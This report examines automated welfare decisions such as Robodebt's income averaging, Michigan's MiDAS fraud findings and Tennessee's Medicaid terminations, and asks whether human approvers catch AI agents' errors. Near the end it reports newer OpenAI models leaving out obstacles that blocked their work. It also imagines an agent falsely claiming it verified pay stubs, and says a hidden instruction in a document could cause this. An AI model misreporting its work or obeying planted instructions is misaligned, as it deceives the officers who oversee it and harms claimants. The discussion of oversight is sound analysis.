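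If the person didn't reply or didn't explain the difference, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights of the job. It treated each share as the person's real income for that fortnight, recalculated the benefit and raised a debt for any apparent overpayment. It did the same to people who logged in and agreed with the tax office's total, according to the official inquiry's report, as quoted in the advocacy group Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Those people could answer truthfully and still get a false debt, because a correct annual total doesn't show when the money arrived.

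A simplified example, with invented benefit rules, shows how large the error could be. A worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, the worker has no earnings and receives a benefit, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight. The worker reports everything correctly and receives the right amount. But the employer's records show a total of A$26,000 for the year, which the software spreads over all 26 fortnights.

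| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit | None (no benefit claimed) | A$0 |
| Cut based on the average | None (no benefit claimed) | A$400 |

Each fortnight on benefit now seems to include A$1,000 of income, which is A$800 above the limit, so the software wrongly calculates an overpayment of A$400. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to A$5,200, although the worker owes nothing. The department could also add a 10% penalty automatically, bringing the bill to A$5,720.

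If the employer had given the job's end date, the software would have averaged the pay over only the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. Averaging is also harmless for someone who earns the same amount all year. It gives wrong results for people who work irregular shifts or move in and out of work, as many people on benefits do.

Averaging can also hide real debts. If someone stays on the benefit all year, earns A$400 a fortnight for half the year and reports none of that income, the agency overpays them A$1,300 under the same rules. But their income averages A$200 a fortnight, which is exactly the limit, so the software finds no debt.

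### From 20,000 investigations a year to 20,000 notices a week

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. They examined the file and contacted the recipient, and they could use legal powers to get information from employers. They also averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real earnings.

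Robodebt removed most of that work. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. At that rate the department could get through a year's discrepancies in 15 weeks.

The additional cases were also less likely than the old ones to involve overpayments. A discrepancy doesn't always mean an overpayment, and the inquiry thought staff had probably already found most of the overpayments in the 20,000 files they checked for each year. The government still expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the new matching.

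The plan should have been stopped after a pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. But senior managers kept measuring success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved.

### The reversed burden of proof

An agency that wants money back normally has to show that the person owes it. Under Robodebt, the department had no real evidence for the debts and assumed people owed them unless they could show otherwise. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, identifies this reversal of the burden of proof as part of what made the scheme unlawful, along with the use of average income where the law required actual income.

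Disproving a debt could require payslips from as long as five years earlier, which people had been given no reason to keep. A missing reply was also weak evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, because the letter might have gone to an old address or the person might have been too ill to deal with it.

The department also had a financial reason not to make replying easier. A Senate committee pointed out that the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their income.

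Once the department raised a debt, current recipients had 28 days to arrange repayment before it automatically withheld part of their benefit. It could take former recipients' tax refunds and savings, and software generated most of the orders to do so. The inquiry knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. It found that their deaths had not led to any proper review of the method.

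### What officials knew about the law

Officials had reason to doubt the scheme's legality before it started. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) sets out the inquiry's account. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department's policy staff added that an averaged debt might be wrong.

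In a February 2015 briefing, officials told ministers of the advice that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February. By 3 March, the draft Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was required and didn't mention averaging.

The inquiry found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. *Australian Robodebt coverup deepens* (Head, 2026), a highly critical article, reports that the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him in March 2026.

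More warnings followed once the debts went out. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered individual benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the Department of Social Services concealed critical information and presented the scheme as lawful. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, quotes the inquiry's commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on the "dishonesty and collusion" used to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

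There is very good evidence that officials knew of serious legal doubts about the scheme, but who knew it was unlawful is still an open question, and no court has ruled on it. The claimants eventually sued for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew of the illegality or was recklessly indifferent to it, but the government settled that claim before trial. The judge who approved the settlement thought the case was stronger for the years after 2017, by which time the problems were well known.

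### What the scheme cost

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it couldn't lawfully raise a debt from averaged income alone. The following year it agreed to cancel the debts and refund the money. By the court's figures, the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

A class action settlement in 2021 paid about A$112 million. Then the inquiry published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and two victims tried to reopen the case. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

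Most people who repaid money on a false debt can receive A$1,750 without proving further loss. Those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment and may receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Some bereaved relatives can also claim. The final payments are due by the end of July 2028, about 13 years after the debt scheme began.

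The New Daily reports that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That total appears to include about A$1 billion in debts that the government cancelled before collecting. Nobody lawfully owed that money, so the government didn't lose it. Refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.4 billion. By September 2019 the government had also spent A$606 million running the scheme.

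### Would a human approver have prevented the harm?

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the inquiry found removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. But someone approving each debt by checking the notice against the department's own rules would have found nothing wrong. The tax figure was genuine, the software had divided it correctly, and the recipient hadn't explained the difference.

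Having staff in the process evidently didn't make the method lawful in the scheme's first year. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists the first version after the pilot as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG is the tax system through which employers report wages). The online system began replacing it in July 2016, but the Federal Court dates the unlawful scheme from about July 2015.

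Staff who suspected a mistake couldn't always act on it, either. In early 2017 a Centrelink whistleblower claimed officers weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence the person or their employer had already provided. A media statement dismissed the allegations as incorrect. The department then introduced a manual check, which the inquiry took as tacit confirmation of some of the concerns.

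Members of the appeals tribunal were far more independent than any approver would have been, and they rejected debts based on averaged income. But they could only decide the cases people brought to them, and the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

The older process protected people mainly because an investigator had to gather evidence, which takes time. If approving a notice took five minutes and investigating a case properly took five hours, handling 20,000 a week would take 44 full-time staff for approvals but more than 2,600 for investigations. (Both times are invented, and the staffing figures assume a 38-hour week.) A department in a hurry could easily staff the approvals and still send out nearly as many false debts as it would without them.

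An approver might well have caught errors in individual cases, such as an employer the software had counted twice. But the approver would have needed the power to refuse every debt that lacked evidence of fortnightly earnings to prevent the main harm. Few junior officials would have that power when ministers were promoting the policy. Someone independent, with the authority to stop the whole scheme, needed to examine the method before the first letter went out.

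### The inquiry's recommendations on automation

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal framework for automated government services and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted all of the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but three years later it had not put these two into effect.

Officials published a consultation paper on the framework in November 2024. According to Carney, the government didn't return to the subject until July 2026. The Attorney-General is to lead the work (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). In September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require risk assessments and generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements (OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*). The government has also proposed an AI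 safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). It is unclear whether that regulator would audit welfare systems.

Carney doubts that the reforms so far would stop another Robodebt. They have improved the ways an individual can challenge a decision, but very few people use them, and software can make thousands of decisions before a tribunal hears the first appeal. Carney also asks what would happen if an equally inaccurate scheme were lawful. Robodebt survived complaints, media criticism and an Ombudsman's investigation, and ended only when the government had to defend its legality in court, so a lawful scheme with a serious arithmetical error might have lasted much longer.

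### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, also averaged income. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. If the software spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks, someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden wages in March.

According to a 2019 federal appeals court ruling in a lawsuit by some of the claimants, the system next sent the person a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. If they didn't answer within 10 days, the system recorded fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after their benefits ended.

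The reversal of the burden of proof was even harsher here than in Australia. Fraud involves intent, and neither a mismatch in wage records nor an unanswered questionnaire shows that anyone meant to deceive. At the time, the penalty could be four times the overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from the person's wages and tax refunds.

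Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as "designed to operate without human oversight". WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that by August 2017 Michigan's unemployment agency had reviewed more than 62,000 of the fraud findings, had reversed about 44,000 (70%), and was refunding $20.8 million.

None of the people in those 62,000 cases had appealed, so an agency that judged MiDAS by the number of appeals would have counted all 44,000 false findings as correct. People may not appeal because they never see the notice, don't understand it or can't afford a lawyer, so a low appeal rate is poor evidence that debts are accurate.

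#### Cases in which staff took part

Findings were more often right when staff took part. Robert Charette reported in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that software alone had decided about 40,000 of the cases, and that 85% of those findings were wrong. About 22,600 other cases had involved some human work, and 44% of those findings were wrong. That makes about 44,000 false findings in all, which matches the total in WKAR's report.

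The auditor general's figure of 93% came from a smaller set of cases, which may explain why it is higher than 85%. Partway through its review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had looked at that year. The agency didn't say how many of those cases staff had originally handled.

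The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't show how many errors the staff prevented, because they may have received different cases, such as more of those in which the claimant had replied. Even if human involvement halved the error rate, close to half of the people accused were still innocent. A worker who starts with a case already marked "fraud" and has no new evidence can do little to correct a mistake.

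#### The court ruling and settlement

In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, in this case a fair procedure before the state took their money. The state agreed to settle for $20 million that autumn. It had already reformed its fraud process in 2017, and it later hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract.

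### What an AI agent could do with a discrepancy

Both systems acted on discrepancies without investigating them further. An agency should investigate a discrepancy first, and raise a debt only when it has evidence of what the person earned and when.

An AI agent could do much of that work. If Rosa's reported income for August didn't match her employer's records, the agent could ask the employer for dated pay records, separate July's back pay from August's wages, and recalculate her benefit. If this explained the difference, it could close the inquiry without contacting her. If she still seemed to owe $80, it could send the calculation and the documents to a person, who would decide whether to raise the debt.

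Having an AI agent request payroll records might be better than what Australia had before Robodebt, when staff left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined because checking them cost too much. An agent could request records for many more of these cases, which would give the agency less excuse to guess what people earned. However, employers would have to answer all those requests, and some would have closed or lost their records.

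If neither Rosa nor her employer can supply the records, the agency should drop the debt. Some people who hid income would then keep money they weren't entitled to, sometimes by ignoring the agency's letters. The agency can reduce these losses by checking soon after the payment, while the records still exist. It can't make up for missing records by averaging income, since Robodebt's pilot indicated that most of its interventions would produce debts that were probably wrong.

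A language model could also make an incorrect debt harder to spot. Robodebt's software could only divide one number by another, but an agent can write a fluent letter saying it has "reviewed the available income evidence", even if that evidence is an annual total divided by 26. Ordinary software should therefore block any debt unless each pay period has an amount supported by a dated document. The letter to Rosa should list those amounts so she can compare them with her payslips.

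A penalty also requires evidence of intent. A person should decide whether Rosa meant to mislead the agency, after giving her a real chance to explain, and should not treat her failure to reply as an admission. The agency should wait to collect the debt until her dispute is resolved, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended for Australia. Rosa may need the $80 for food, and waiting another month for it costs the state almost nothing.

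## Suspending and ending payments

An agency that wrongly claims a debt can wait to collect it until the claimant has disputed it. If it wrongly ends a benefit, the claimant loses money on the next payment day, often long before anyone hears an appeal. Suppose Rosa's state mistakenly stops her $520 monthly benefit and takes three months to restore it. The state can then pay her the missing $1,560, but her family will already have eaten less, and she may be facing eviction if she spent the rent money on food.

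People who lose health cover may miss treatment. Backdating their cover can pay for visits they have already made, but it doesn't give them the care they missed. According to *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, Carlissa Caudill, who had advanced lung disease, phoned the state's Medicaid programme in June 2019. Her doctor wanted to treat her for pneumonia, but she couldn't afford the visit and her cover was about to run out. Six days later the state admitted a mistake and backdated her cover.

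### Australia's automatic cancellations

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers on benefits can lose money if they miss required tasks, such as attending appointments or applying for enough jobs. Outside contractors set most people's tasks and record a demerit when someone misses a task without a valid reason. Someone with five demerits can enter the "penalty zone", where the first missed task costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third ends the benefit. The person then gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again.

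Few people in this position can absorb such a loss. The usual payment rates in 2025 were A$715.10 to A$836.50 a fortnight, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). One estimate of the poverty line for a single adult was higher, at A$978 a fortnight.

Until April 2022, officials at Services Australia had to apply the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials could decide whether to apply it. They now also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

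The law now required officials to consider both whether the person had a reasonable excuse and whether the penalty was too harsh, but nobody changed the software to include the second question. If an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse, the software cancelled the payment immediately. Officials had no way to record that the penalty was too harsh, and in practice they didn't consider it. The agencies unlawfully cut off 964 people in this way between April 2022 and July 2024, even though a person took part in each decision.

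The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024. The software then wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments under a separate rule, for people who don't get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. The department didn't pause that rule until 24 September. The 964 may be only a small part of the problem. In discussing the separate rule, the Ombudsman cites a Guardian analysis that found more than 300,000 Australians had their payments cancelled illegally.

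#### Why the checks missed the error

The department's policy staff thought the new wording would bring the law into line with existing practice, so they didn't plan to change anything. They assumed the department's lawyers knew about the automatic cancellations. The lawyers, who had never meant the new wording to support automated decisions, assumed the policy staff understood it.

Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and told the department it was "critically important" to meet. The department replied that the bill wasn't meant to change any processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

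Both agencies had quality checks, but the department tested its software against its own business rules, which nobody had updated. Services Australia checked whether decisions had a legal basis, but it believed the law still allowed automatic cancellation. An AI agent could likewise pass a test because the people who wrote the answer key had misread the law.

A better test would have used an invented case whose outcome should change under the new law, such as the person who missed the morning appointment and came in the afternoon. The software had no way to record that this person had no reasonable excuse but should keep the payment, and a tester would have discovered this just by trying to enter it.

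#### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice about it, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have acted on the first warning, but thought the March draft was enough reason to act.

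A pause would have cost the government little. The 964 cases averaged about 36 a month, and four weeks' payment was worth roughly A$1,500, so the cost would have been about A$54,000 a month even if every cancellation had been lawful. By waiting for firmer advice, the department left people who had almost no money to bear the risk of a mistake.

It also didn't announce the pause at the time. In February 2025 Services Australia was still warning job seekers that it might cancel their payments if they missed another task.

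#### Compensation and the restart

In December 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* reported that First Nations people made up 46% of those unlawfully cut off, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. The software applied the same rule to everyone in the penalty zone, so the gap probably arose earlier, in who ended up there. But without discretion, officials lost their last chance to consider someone's circumstances, and 24% of those cut off had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness or a mental illness.

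By 1 December 2025, the department had recommended A$936,124.80 in compensation for 651 people, or about A$1,440 each. That is close to four weeks of benefit, and for some people it came more than three years late. The department had decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if officials had used their discretion lawfully. By that test, considering people's circumstances would have changed the outcome for about two thirds of the 964. The true share could be higher, because the department worked from old files that may not have recorded why someone missed an appointment.

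Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman found this unfair because it made people search for years-old evidence to repair the agencies' mistake.

The government then announced A$44 million to repair the system, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that officials would consider matters such as family violence and the risk of homelessness before cutting or ending a payment.

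In August 2026 the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, set out a staged restart in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Penalties for repeatedly missing tasks are to stay on hold until early 2027 while the department builds in human decisions. On 26 October, the department resumed cancelling the payments of people who don't reconnect within four weeks. That month it also began inviting people to claim compensation, and it says it will consider both financial and non-financial losses. The 2022 law also required the department to adopt a set of safeguards for digital services, but by late October 2026 it had only a draft.

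### Medicaid renewals after the pandemic

American states stopped ending most people's Medicaid cover in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They started again in April 2023 and had about a year to review everyone. Software renewed people's cover if the state's existing data confirmed they were eligible. Everyone else had to return a form or risk losing their cover.

KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *As Medicaid Unwinding Concludes in Most States* that more than 56 million people kept their Medicaid coverage and more than 25 million lost it. KFF also found, in *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, that 61% of the renewals were automatic and that 69% of the people removed lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form. This means software renewed coverage for roughly 34 million people without asking them for anything, while states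 removed about 17 million without establishing that they were ineligible. Many of the 17 million may no longer have qualified, but nobody can tell how many from missing forms.

#### Testing the household instead of the person

In many states the software also failed to renew people whose eligibility it could confirm. Suppose a mother and her two children have an income of 150% of the federal poverty level, and their state's limit is 133% for adults and 200% for children. The state has enough data to renew the children but needs more information about the mother. It should renew the children and send a form about her alone. Instead, the faulty software treated the family as a unit, so one person who couldn't be renewed automatically blocked automatic renewal for everyone (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *State Response Due Today on Ex Parte Noncompliance Issue Impacting Kids Coverage*,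 2023). If the form then got lost in the mail, the children lost their cover too.

CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told states in a 2023 letter, *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements*, that this error affected children most because their income limits are generally higher than adults'. HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries* reported that 29 states and Washington, D.C., admitted the error and that about 500,000 people would regain coverage.

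CMS told the affected states to pause procedural terminations for these people and restore their coverage retroactively, according to the American Medical Association's *State Advocacy Update* (2023). KFF's *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?* found that the share of renewals completed automatically rose from 57% to 68% in the seventh month of the reviews, partly because of this enforcement. The states already had the information needed to renew the children's coverage, so they could fix the error without asking families for more paperwork.

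Automating less was no safer. In Texas, automatic renewals were "barely happening at all", according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023), and the state had already ended cover for between 500,000 and 750,000 children. Some of these children were probably ineligible, but every family had to go through a paper process that software could have spared many of them.

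### Tennessee's automated terminations

In 2019, Tennessee launched a new Medicaid eligibility system built by Deloitte. Unlike the two systems it replaced, it could make automated decisions, and it could often approve a renewal overnight without human involvement. But when the state moved its old records into the new system, some people were listed in the wrong household and therefore with the wrong address.

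The system merged DiJuana Davis's family with another that had the same case number, then sent her mail to the wrong address. When she didn't answer letters she had never received, it ended coverage for her and her five children. She found out when she phoned three days later, and couldn't have a medically necessary operation that the state had already approved.

The state couldn't tell which other families it had mixed up, so it relied on people to appeal or apply again. A worker who had opened Davis's file before the termination might have noticed the approved operation and contacted the surgeon's office to find her, while the software only had to record that no reply had come.

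Missing data also led the state to end Medicaid coverage for people who still qualified. Some disabled people keep Medicaid under special rules after they stop receiving Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal disability and old-age benefit. For several months, the new system didn't consistently load the indicators that would prompt it to consider those rules, and staff who were supposed to look for the indicators elsewhere didn't always do so.

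Caudill's case was even simpler, because anyone receiving SSI qualifies for Medicaid in Tennessee, and her lawyers later told the state that she received it. Before ending her cover, the state had sent her a questionnaire with no question about SSI. She filled it in and wrote about her lung disease in the margin. The system still classified her as outside every group the programme covered.

The state's letters made such mistakes hard to challenge. More than 179,000 people received one that cited a 95-page collection of rules instead of the specific rule behind the decision. If people sent missing papers within 90 days of losing coverage, the state had to review their case and, if they qualified, cover them for the gap. The termination letters didn't mention this. An official told the court that the state left it out so that people wouldn't delay sending their papers, but gave no evidence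 that they would.

In August 2024 the court ruled that Tennessee had violated the federal Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The plaintiffs failed to prove some of their other claims. According to Grusin and Edwards (2024), in *Case Explainer*, the court ordered both sides to discuss remedies. (Both work for the National Health Law Program, which helped bring the case.)

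### What should happen when information is missing

Tennessee's system ended Davis's cover because it received no reply, but the state was at fault for the missing reply. Similar gaps will appear whenever an AI agent handles renewals. A wage database may be offline, a scan may be unreadable, or the agent may crash halfway through a case. These failures aren't evidence about the claimant, who often can't fix them. The software should record "the database didn't respond" separately from "the database has no record of this person", and an agency's technical failure should never end a payment.

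It is harder to know what to do when a claimant hasn't answered a genuine request. The agency could stop the payment until the claimant gets in touch, continue it until the next regular review, or continue it for a limited time while a worker investigates.

Suppose an agent can't confirm whether 1,000 households like Rosa's still qualify, and that each receives $520 a month. In fact 700 still qualify and 300 don't. Sorting out a case takes two months, and the next regular review is a year away. (All of these figures are invented.)

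| If information is missing | 700 eligible households | Overpaid to 300 ineligible households |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the payment | Wait two months for a total of $728,000 | $0 |
| Continue until the next review | Lose nothing | $1,872,000 |
| Continue for two months while a worker checks | Lose nothing | $312,000 |

Continuing payments for two months costs the treasury at most $312,000, or about $446 for each eligible household that would otherwise have gone without food money for that time. The agency also has to pay for 1,000 checks, but stopping the payments would bring hundreds of appeals and new applications. Some eligible families would never come back, and the treasury would save money on them only because the agency had wrongly cut them off.

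The result depends on how many of the households still qualify. If only 100 of the 1,000 did, continuing payments for two months would cost $936,000, or $9,360 for each eligible household. So the agency should consider what else it knows about each household. An unreturned form is weak evidence that a household no longer qualifies, especially if other mail to that address has come back. If an employer's records show that someone has started a well-paid job, there is more reason to doubt that they still qualify, and a worker should check that case first.

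In the penalty zone of Australia's system, software automatically suspends a payment when someone misses a task. The Ombudsman recommended that people ideally get five days to respond first. This delay could help many people, though not all of them are in the penalty zone. ACOSS (2025), an advocacy group for people on low incomes, counted 1 million payment suspensions under the framework in a year.

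An AI agent could do much of the searching during those days or months. It could try a second phone number, look for another family with the same case number, or find the missing wage in a different database. If it finds that the person still qualifies, it can renew the benefit. Otherwise, it should pass the file to a worker with a list of what it tried.

A time limit also needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. If payments stop automatically after two months, an office with a three-month backlog will cut people off before anyone has looked at their files. Payments should continue until a worker decides the case. The agency then bears the cost of its own backlog, which gives it a reason to hire more staff. The worker could still end the benefit of someone who hasn't answered after several attempts to reach them in different ways, as long as the person can restart it easily and receive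 the missed payments if they turn out to have qualified.

#### The problem of overpayments

Continuing to pay people who don't qualify creates overpayments, and the agency may later demand the money back. For a family that has already spent it on food, a debt of $1,040 could be worse than losing the benefit two months earlier. Some people might also learn to ignore letters because doing so gets them two more months of payments.

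The agency can limit both problems. It can warn people that they may have to repay the extra payments, let them turn those payments down, and reclaim the money only from those who knowingly hid a change. It can also refuse a second extension to someone who ignored its letters the last time without good reason. The treasury would then have to write off some of the $312,000 to avoid cutting off 700 eligible families.

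Some apparent overpayments also turn out to be money the agency owed. In May 2019 Tennessee told Michael Hill, a disabled man, that his income was too high for Medicaid. His sister appealed, and the state continued his coverage during the appeal, except for an interruption that it later admitted was a mistake and reversed. The state did not review his records properly until April 2020, when it accepted that he had qualified and so had been owed those 11 months of coverage.

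In SNAP, however, the payment error rate gives states a financial reason to stop payments quickly. For example, a state might doubt 1,000 payments, of which 300 are incorrect. If it continued them all while it checked, the 300 could raise its error rate, but if it stopped them all, the 700 families it wrongly cut off wouldn't affect the rate. USDA could remove this incentive by excluding from the error rate payments that a state continues for a short, fixed period while a worker checks them.

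## Whether a human approver catches the errors

An approval gate is a point in the software where an action can't take effect until a named person authorises it. If an AI agent mistakenly proposes to end Rosa's benefit, her payments continue until an officer agrees. But the officer may approve every proposal. Rosa would then still lose her benefit, and the officer's approval would make the decision look more careful than it was.

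*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that staff can use their own judgement, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that such oversight works, and Green concludes that most research suggests it doesn't. An approval requirement can do harm by reassuring people about software they might otherwise have rejected. It can also shift blame from the managers who bought the software to the officer who approved the decision.

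### How people handle an algorithm's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer might approve ending Rosa's benefit even though a pay stub in the file contradicts the agent. Or, because the agent raised no alert, the officer might not notice that Rosa gets too little. Researchers have found both kinds of mistake in many fields, among experts as well as beginners.

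Green describes how police in London checked matches suggested by a live facial recognition system. They judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were, although nobody required them to accept its suggestions.

American judges often reject a risk tool's advice to release a defendant before trial, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Frequent overrides therefore don't show that people are catching errors. A benefits officer might overrule the software mainly to stop payments that it was right to continue.

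Laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. Advice from an algorithm can make predictions more accurate overall, but people are usually wrong about when to depart from it. The advice can also change what people pay attention to. In simulated court cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score. An agent that highlights a gap in Rosa's wages could similarly draw an officer's attention away from her rent or household size.

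Some evidence suggests that human approvers do catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the score's errors. Supervisors there have full discretion over the decision.

Much of this research also tests people on predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. An officer can check Rosa's August wages against a pay stub, so an approver in a benefits office should be able to do better than a judge with a risk score, at least on questions of that kind. Deciding whether Rosa meant to mislead the agency is much more like the judge's task.

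### Poland's reluctant counsellors

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, explains that a counsellor filled in a 24-item questionnaire and the software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points. Anyone with more than 59 points went into the third profile, for people rated hardest to employ, which in practice shut them out of most training and job programmes. The researchers estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

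A counsellor could in principle change the result, but the rules made this difficult, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors so seldom objected. Many were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, partly because of the policy and how each office operated, including electronic surveillance, management and working conditions. Some counsellors worked around the software without openly correcting it.

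An override rate doesn't capture disagreement when a counsellor changes an answer instead of overriding the result. Suppose someone scored 60 points, which put them in the third profile, and the counsellor thought that profile was wrong. Changing one eight-point answer would have lowered the score to 52 and moved the person to the second profile, and the records would have shown that the counsellor agreed with the computer. Australia's aged-care assessors face the same temptation to change answers, since they can't override the funding level their tool sets.

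A low override rate is hard to interpret because the software may be right nearly all the time, staff may not notice its mistakes, or they may notice and keep quiet.

### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

The best recent figures on approving an agent's actions come from programming. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software, and in its manual mode it asks the user before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Their review would be perfect if the 3% they rejected were exactly the commands that were wrong.

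To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

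Anthropic published these results to support replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake. The drop from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. A trained officer deciding about someone's food benefits would probably take more care. But the officer's errors may be harder to spot, because a wrongful termination of benefits usually looks like a correct one, whereas the planted commands were obviously dangerous.

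Users responded very differently when Claude presented a plan for a whole task, rejecting it 39% of the time. Some of them probably just preferred another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught. Still, people seem to think harder about one substantial proposal than about the fortieth small request for permission. To process Rosa's renewal, an agent might open her file, search a wage database, draft a letter and change her record. Asking the officer to approve every step would wear out the officer's attention by the time the agent proposed ending Rosa's benefit.

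### Why approvers miss errors

An approver can miss an error for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

The approver often reads only the agent's summary of its own work. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions.

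In Rosa's case, the agent might fail to open her second August pay stub, estimate her income from the first, and report that it had "verified income from pay stubs". The officer would have no reason to object. This could happen by accident, but someone could also cause it deliberately by hiding an instruction in a document.

Asking the agent for fuller explanations might not help. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendation more, even when it was wrong.

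Some approvers have no evidence to check. Dutch officials who reviewed high-scoring childcare claims couldn't see what had raised the score. An officer who can't open a pay stub can only check whether the agent's summary of it is consistent with itself.

Other approvers see the error but can't act on it. Australian officials, for instance, had no way to record that a job seeker's penalty was too harsh. A "reject" button also helps little if a manager sends the case back until somebody approves it.

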